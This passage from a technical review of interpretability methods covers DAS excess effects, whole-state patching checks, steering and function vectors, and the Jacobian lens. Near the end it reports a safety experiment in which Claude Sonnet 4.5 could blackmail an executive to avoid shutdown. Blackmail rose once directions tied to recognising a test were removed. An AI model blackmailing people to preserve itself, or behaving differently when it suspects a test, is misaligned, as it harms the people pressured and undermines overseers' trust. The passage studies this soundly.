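Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output at the point halfway between them. To first order, copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Swapping along a unit vector d changes the state by (d · Δ)d, and so the output by (w · d)(d · Δ). If d₁ to d_n are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the whole space, then

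w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + … + (w · d_n)(d_n · Δ).

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number. The formula is exact in the toy network because that network is linear, and the effects of 4, −4 and 4 add up to 4.

The largest effect that any single direction can have is

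½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|),

which a swap achieves when d points exactly halfway between w and Δ. In the toy network this is about 8.3, so the output would go from 1 to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5. Relative to the whole, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ), where θ is the angle between w and Δ. The ratio is 1 if they point the same way and grows as they approach a right angle.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Because it still falls with a larger effect after the swap has matched the source input's effect, training moves d towards the halfway direction. That direction mixes the change the input made with a change the output is sensitive to, so it has a bigger effect without necessarily representing the variable more cleanly.

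Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect T.

In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could produce an effect larger than T, and DAS trained with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a squared error that targeted T typically gave an effect within 3% of T. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and Δ was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3T.

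In six of the smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small (median 0.04T), but one in ten was larger than 0.43T.

Much of the excess came from attention. A head may attend little to a word on both the base and the source input, so copying the word's whole state leaves that attention low. Swapping along a learned direction can raise it by using the difference between the two states, as the toy swap used h₁ to activate h₂. Freezing all later attention weights at their values from the base run removed 58% of the excess, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

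### The proposed check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same place. Since some effects appear only when two parts of a sentence change together, they copy the state both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever shows the larger effect. They then proceed as follows:

1. Measure this whole-state effect, with its margin of error.
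2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose.
3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

Freezing attention in each case also shows how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The first three rows use the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the last uses a sentence about a doctor that ends in "I felt very".

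| Where the swap happens | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50T | 0.31T | 0.30T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10T | 0.86T | 0.09T |
| Last state before the output | 1T | 2.98T | 2.98T |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49T | 0.43T |

Copying the whole state of "cherished" in layer 10 shows that it accounts for about a tenth of the model's answer. Swapping the learned direction there suggests that it accounts for most of the answer, but this effect also falls to about a tenth once attention is frozen.

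The check changes how to read some published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models, almost the entire gap came from effects beyond those the network produces itself. A high CausalGym score therefore partly reflects that the method searches for large effects.

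Some reported excesses over whole-state patching are uncertain. An earlier study reported that a sentiment direction scored 109.8%, on a scale where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. The rerun gave 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so it is unclear whether this direction scores higher than the whole state.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS is at least restricted to straight directions. Networks may also encode variables in curved ways, so a more general method could learn any reversible transformation of the state, swap a variable in the transformed state, and then transform back.

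Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently flexible map makes the test trivial, because under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. The map can then, in effect, identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variables itself and find a state that makes the network give the required answer.

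Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve it. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map may therefore contain some information about the network, but they found no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy.

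Requiring straight directions prevents this failure, but not the excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, which a single straight direction can produce. Patching the whole state avoids both problems. If you transform a state, replace all of it with the source's transformed state and then transform back, you always get the source's state, whatever the map.

### What whole-state patching can settle

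Whole-state patching is a good baseline because it requires no training. It copies a state the network computed on one input into its run on another. If this changes the answer, the difference between the two inputs can affect the answer through that location. If swapping a learned direction changes the answer much more, replacing the whole state does not produce the extra change.

Copying the whole state can't identify which feature in it matters, because every feature is copied together. Carefully matched inputs help narrow this down. Makelov and colleagues' prompts differed only in the order of the names, so the large effect of copying the residual stream is good evidence that GPT-2 uses name order. A large effect also doesn't always show where the network computes something. Copying the last state before the output always has the full effect, because every influence on the answer passes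 through it.

A result of zero isn't conclusive either. Another component may carry the same information, as in min(a + b, 1). The effect may also need changes in three or more parts of the sentence, but Tanyel and Ayvaz's check covers at most two.

The copied state is natural, but the run as a whole may not be, because the rest of the network still has values from the base input. In Pythia-410m, copying only the adjective and verb states in two of the later layers moved the answer by 120% to 122% of T, which is more than replacing the entire input did.

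The comparison also measures only the size of an effect, not how it arises. In the toy network, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so this direction would pass the check even though it works through a dormant unit. Ruling this out requires tracing what writes to the direction and what reads from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for their residual-stream direction. The heads known to produce the name-order signal write to it, and natural prompts with different name orders have clearly different values along it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, far higher than for two random directions.

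## Steering and Jacobian directions: a handle on the output or a state the model computes with

A steering vector can be even further from a model's ordinary activity than a swapped direction, because its length doesn't have to come from another input. Even if adding one changes the model's behaviour as intended, it may not put the model into the state it normally enters when it behaves that way. Shih and colleagues' condition is that later computation must use the edited state correctly. They found one kind of edit that meets this condition, but also steering vectors that work with no sign of meeting it.

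### Editing a state that the model goes on to update

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. They used two sets of rules, called Q₈ and D₈, which differ only in how the moves change the hidden bit.

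At the token where the hidden bit had just appeared in the written record, they edited the activation in layer 12 and left the token itself alone. Let μ(s) be the average activation there when the state is s, and let s̃ be the same state with the other hidden bit. The edit is

z_new = z + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 directions associated with the hidden bit. These directions are the "register". The edit is never longer than the average natural difference between the two states.

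After the edit, the activation encodes a different value of the hidden bit than the written token does. The researchers tested the model on items where the two values lead to different next states. The model's next answer followed the edited value 80% of the time under Q₈ and 91% under D₈, compared with about 2% for edits along equally many random directions.

An edit that simply promotes one answer could also produce that result, so Shih and colleagues added two controls. In the move-swap control, they kept the edited state and changed the next move. If one move takes the edited state to hidden bit 0 and another takes it to 1, an edit that only promoted 0 would produce 0 after both. Instead, the model's answer matched the bit for the move it was given more often than the bit for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under Q₈ and 68 under D₈.

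In the conflicting-continuation control, the activation for the edited state came from a single real run in which a different move followed and led to the opposite hidden bit. If the activation had carried that run's answer, the model would have repeated it. The model did so on 20% of items under Q₈ and 10% under D₈, and on the rest it applied the current move to the edited state. A Mistral model trained the same way passed both controls by wider margins.

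For comparison, one other version of the Qwen model had no training on the task, and another had learned from final answers without the intermediate states. In both, the hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token, because the token itself spells it out, but the edit left their next answers at chance. The information was therefore equally available in all three models, and only the one trained to write out intermediate states computed its next step from it.

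It is less clear how much that model depends on the register when it is unedited. Under Q₈, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the preference for the edited result. But with that connection cut, the model apparently still got 82% of unedited updates right, compared with 50% for guessing. If so, it must have another way to get the hidden bit, perhaps by reading the written token before layer 12. The controls show that the model can compute from the register, but not that the register is its only source.

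### Steering vectors far longer than natural changes

The other experiments used function vectors, a common kind of steering vector. To make one for translation into Spanish, researchers give a model ten worked examples and a new word, and record the outputs of the few attention heads that help most with the task. They build the vector from the average of those outputs over many prompts. They then add the vector while the model processes a shuffled prompt, in which the examples pair words with the wrong translations.

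If the vector recreates the state that a correct prompt produces, then copying the activation from a correct prompt should also work, as should a steering vector of natural length. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions with Qwen2.5-7B on changing present-tense verbs to the past tense and with Llama-3.1-8B on translation. In the table, an effect of 1 equals the effect of copying the correct prompt's activation at the final token in every remaining layer. This copying produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model.

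| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change, stretched to the steering vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's steering vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

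The full-length vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, dividing the full effect by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the effect of the natural-length vector. A small effect per unit of length, multiplied by the vector's length, can therefore explain the full effect without the output being unusually sensitive to this vector. The Llama figures are too noisy to tell whether the effect grows in proportion to length there.

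The choice of direction also mattered more in Llama, where only the vector built for the task had a substantial effect. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one, so a researcher who tested only the intended vector would have had no reason to doubt that it encoded the past tense.

The failure of the one-layer copy shows that steering did not recreate the natural activation at the edited layer, but not whether it recreates one in a later layer. The edits were in the seventh and eighth blocks, and all the attention heads that supplied the vectors are in later layers. On an ordinary run, the model may not have gathered the task information at the final token by the time it reaches the edited blocks, which would leave little to copy.

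A follow-up by Shih and colleagues on four tasks makes it less likely that the model turns an added vector into a lasting task state. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had created such a state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

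The experiments used one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and edited only the final token, so these results don't show how often steering fails to recreate a natural state. They do show that steering can succeed without recreating one. In the state-tracking task, for another example, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of test items, not far below the register edit's 80%, although at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay along the register's directions.

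### What a working edit is evidence for

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability researchers often draw stronger conclusions from interventions than the interventions support. In their example, changing an activation makes a model refuse more requests. This supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

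They argue more generally that evidence only narrows the possible explanations to a set that would all have produced the same results. For example, a steering vector might increase refusals by setting the variable that the model normally uses to determine whether to refuse, by setting a different variable that happens to make refusals more likely, or by pushing the activations so far that later layers favour refusal for reasons that never arise in practice.

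Steering therefore shows that a direction can be used to change a behaviour, but it takes more evidence to show that the model itself sets and reads a variable along that direction. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants more refusals, but it matters to one who plans to monitor the direction for signs of an upcoming refusal, because the model may refuse without ever moving along it. The move-swap control provides some of that evidence, since the competing explanations don't predict that the effect of an edit will change correctly with the next move. That control is hard to reproduce for something like refusal, because few behaviours have such clear rules for what should happen next.

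### The Jacobian lens

A method from Anthropic begins with sensitivity and tests for use afterwards. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it is about to. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream near the end of the network at the same token or a later one. The average E is over tokens and 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A small push along the direction for "spider" raises the logit of "spider", now or later, on average across contexts.

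They call these directions J-lens vectors. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's output step and list the highest-scoring tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

So far this is only an averaged gradient, with the blindness to saturation that averaged gradients can have. The evidence of use comes from swaps. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers write the activation as

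h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + rest

and replace it with b·v_spider + a·v_ant + rest. The amounts a and b come from the model's own activation, so the edit isn't a push of arbitrary length, although the researchers make it at every token and in many layers. After the swap, the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, swaps changed the top answer as intended 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

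A further experiment resembles the move-swap control. The researchers made the same swap of France for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A vector that only promoted "Beijing" could not have produced all three answers. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present along its J-lens vector, and number words did worst. Either the model represents small numbers along other directions, or its calculations with them don't use this format.

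Alternatively, the direction for an intermediate concept may already contain some of the answer. The model might form "Paris" by adding a general direction for French things to one for capital cities, without a separate step to work out the country. If so, swapping the country and swapping the city should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Outside researchers rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from only 25 passages. They found that the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so this explanation may be right in some cases.

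### Inside and outside the J-space

Only a few dozen J-lens vectors are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these vectors in positive amounts. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance of activations, which leaves open whether the rest could serve the same function.

To find out, they derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations on prompts about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each. In the naming task, the model picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap succeeds if the new item enters the model's top five answers. In the two-step task, a swap succeeds if the top answer changes to match the new intermediate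 concept.

| What the swap exchanges | Naming task | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the two-step task. The last row indicates that even the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

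The naming results are the less impressive of the two. The lens selects directions because they make the model say particular words, so we should expect them to do that well. The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same length. A part with 7% of the variance has a length of √0.07, or 0.26, relative to the whole vector, and the remainder has a length of 0.96. The rescaling therefore made the J-space part about 3.6 times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the concept vector.

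The two-step results are better evidence of use because the model has to do something with the concept other than say it. Making "spider" a more likely output does not explain why the answer changes to the correct number of legs for another animal.

### Tasks that ignore a swap

A model can use a direction for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

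"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so a researcher who relied on the readout would have concluded that the model used the direction every time. However, the swap covered the question's tokens, so the model may have drawn on the passage's tokens to continue in Spanish.

Another experiment avoids this problem by swapping at every token. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers exchanged numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when it was asked how many characters a line had, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. But when the model continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. No numbers had appeared in the lens in that case, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The model keeps track of line width when it breaks lines,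 but in a form the lens doesn't pick up. A feature's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it.

Removing J-lens directions also affects some tasks much more than others. At each token, the researchers deleted the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

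One of their safety experiments is harder to interpret. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. That may be right, but removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, which changes the text it goes on to reason from. Blocking the same words in the output while leaving the activations alone would help to distinguish a change in what the model recognises from a change in what it writes.

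### What averaging selects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions an averaged Jacobian favours. For a unit vector v, the length of Jv is the product of three quantities:

|Jv| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The first, a(v), is the average size of the network's response to a push along v. The second, ρ_τ(v), measures how consistent the response's direction is across later tokens, and the third, ρ_c(v), measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. A direction that produces a strong response in every context can still have a ρ value of zero if the responses point in opposite directions and cancel.

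How much natural activations vary along v doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may therefore explain arbitrarily little of the activation variance, or arbitrarily much. Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose an activation (x₁, x₂) leads to a final activation of (x₁, x₂) in half of all contexts and (x₁, −x₂) in the other half. (In their version, the sign of the second coordinate also alternates from token to token.) The Jacobians in the two kinds of context, and their average, are

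| Context | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second kind | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Average | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The network responds equally strongly to both coordinates in each context, but its response to x₂ averages to zero across contexts. Every J-lens vector therefore points along x₁ or is zero.

Now let x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, with variances of 0.01 and 1. The selected direction explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the activation variance. If we exchange the two variances, it explains 99%, although every Jacobian is unchanged. With the first pair of variances, x₂ also accounts for 99% of the variance of the *final* activation, so averaging has kept the coordinate that contributes about 1% of that variance and discarded the one that contributes the rest. A feature that favours "yes" or "no" depending on how someone phrases a question could behave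 like x₂.

The J-space's small share of activation variance is therefore not evidence for or against its importance. The proof doesn't undermine the swap results, which come from changing natural activations and observing the answers. But the argument that the model uses the J-space must rest entirely on those experiments, since a high rank in the lens can't support it.

Ostrow and colleagues checked their theory on small transformers trained to track hidden states, where they could adjust each of the three quantities separately. The lens generally ranked the states in the predicted order. They haven't tested the predictions in a large language model, but they showed that in four open-weight models the averaged Jacobian is quite unlike the individual Jacobians in the average.

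### Changing the output measure

The ranking also depends on how the lens weights effects on later tokens. Suppose a push along direction A changes the next four final activations by 1, 1, 1 and 1 along some axis, and an equally long push along B changes them by 1, −1, 1 and −1. The ordinary lens averages over later tokens, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. If we multiply the four changes by 1, −1, 1 and −1 before averaging, A scores 0 and B scores 1. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses whose weights on later tokens oscillate at different frequencies. In their small networks, changing the frequency changed which hidden state ranked first. They suggest that higher frequencies might pick out fast-changing information such as syntax, while the ordinary lens favours slow-changing information such as a document's topic.

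Gurnee and colleagues got fairly similar results with three smaller changes to the measure: using only the current token, using only later tokens, and holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives. They also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, an earlier method that learns to predict the model's final output from its intermediate activations. The tuned lens predicted the output much better, but removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept disturbed the answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the tuned-lens direction. Directions that predict an answer well can therefore be poor guides to the steps that produce it.

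Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain differently why averaging works. They show that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best straight-line prediction of later final activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, and the averaged Jacobian can then differ greatly from that slope. For the saturated attention head whose score gap was always 8 or −8, the best straight line has a slope of about 0.06, nearly 200 times the average gradient. Yan and colleagues' theory includes a correction for non-Gaussian activations, and they find that the total error is largest in early layers, where the lens is known to work badly.

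They also found that a small fraction of token positions accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Building the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions made it considerably better at revealing the right intermediate concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made a related improvement. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also changes how the backward pass computes the Jacobians and filters out spurious tokens. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

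Directions that are better for reading a model's intermediate concepts are not necessarily better for intervening on the model. In a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, directions computed with ordinary gradients were slightly better at revealing intermediate concepts, but removing directions computed with attention held fixed could have larger effects.
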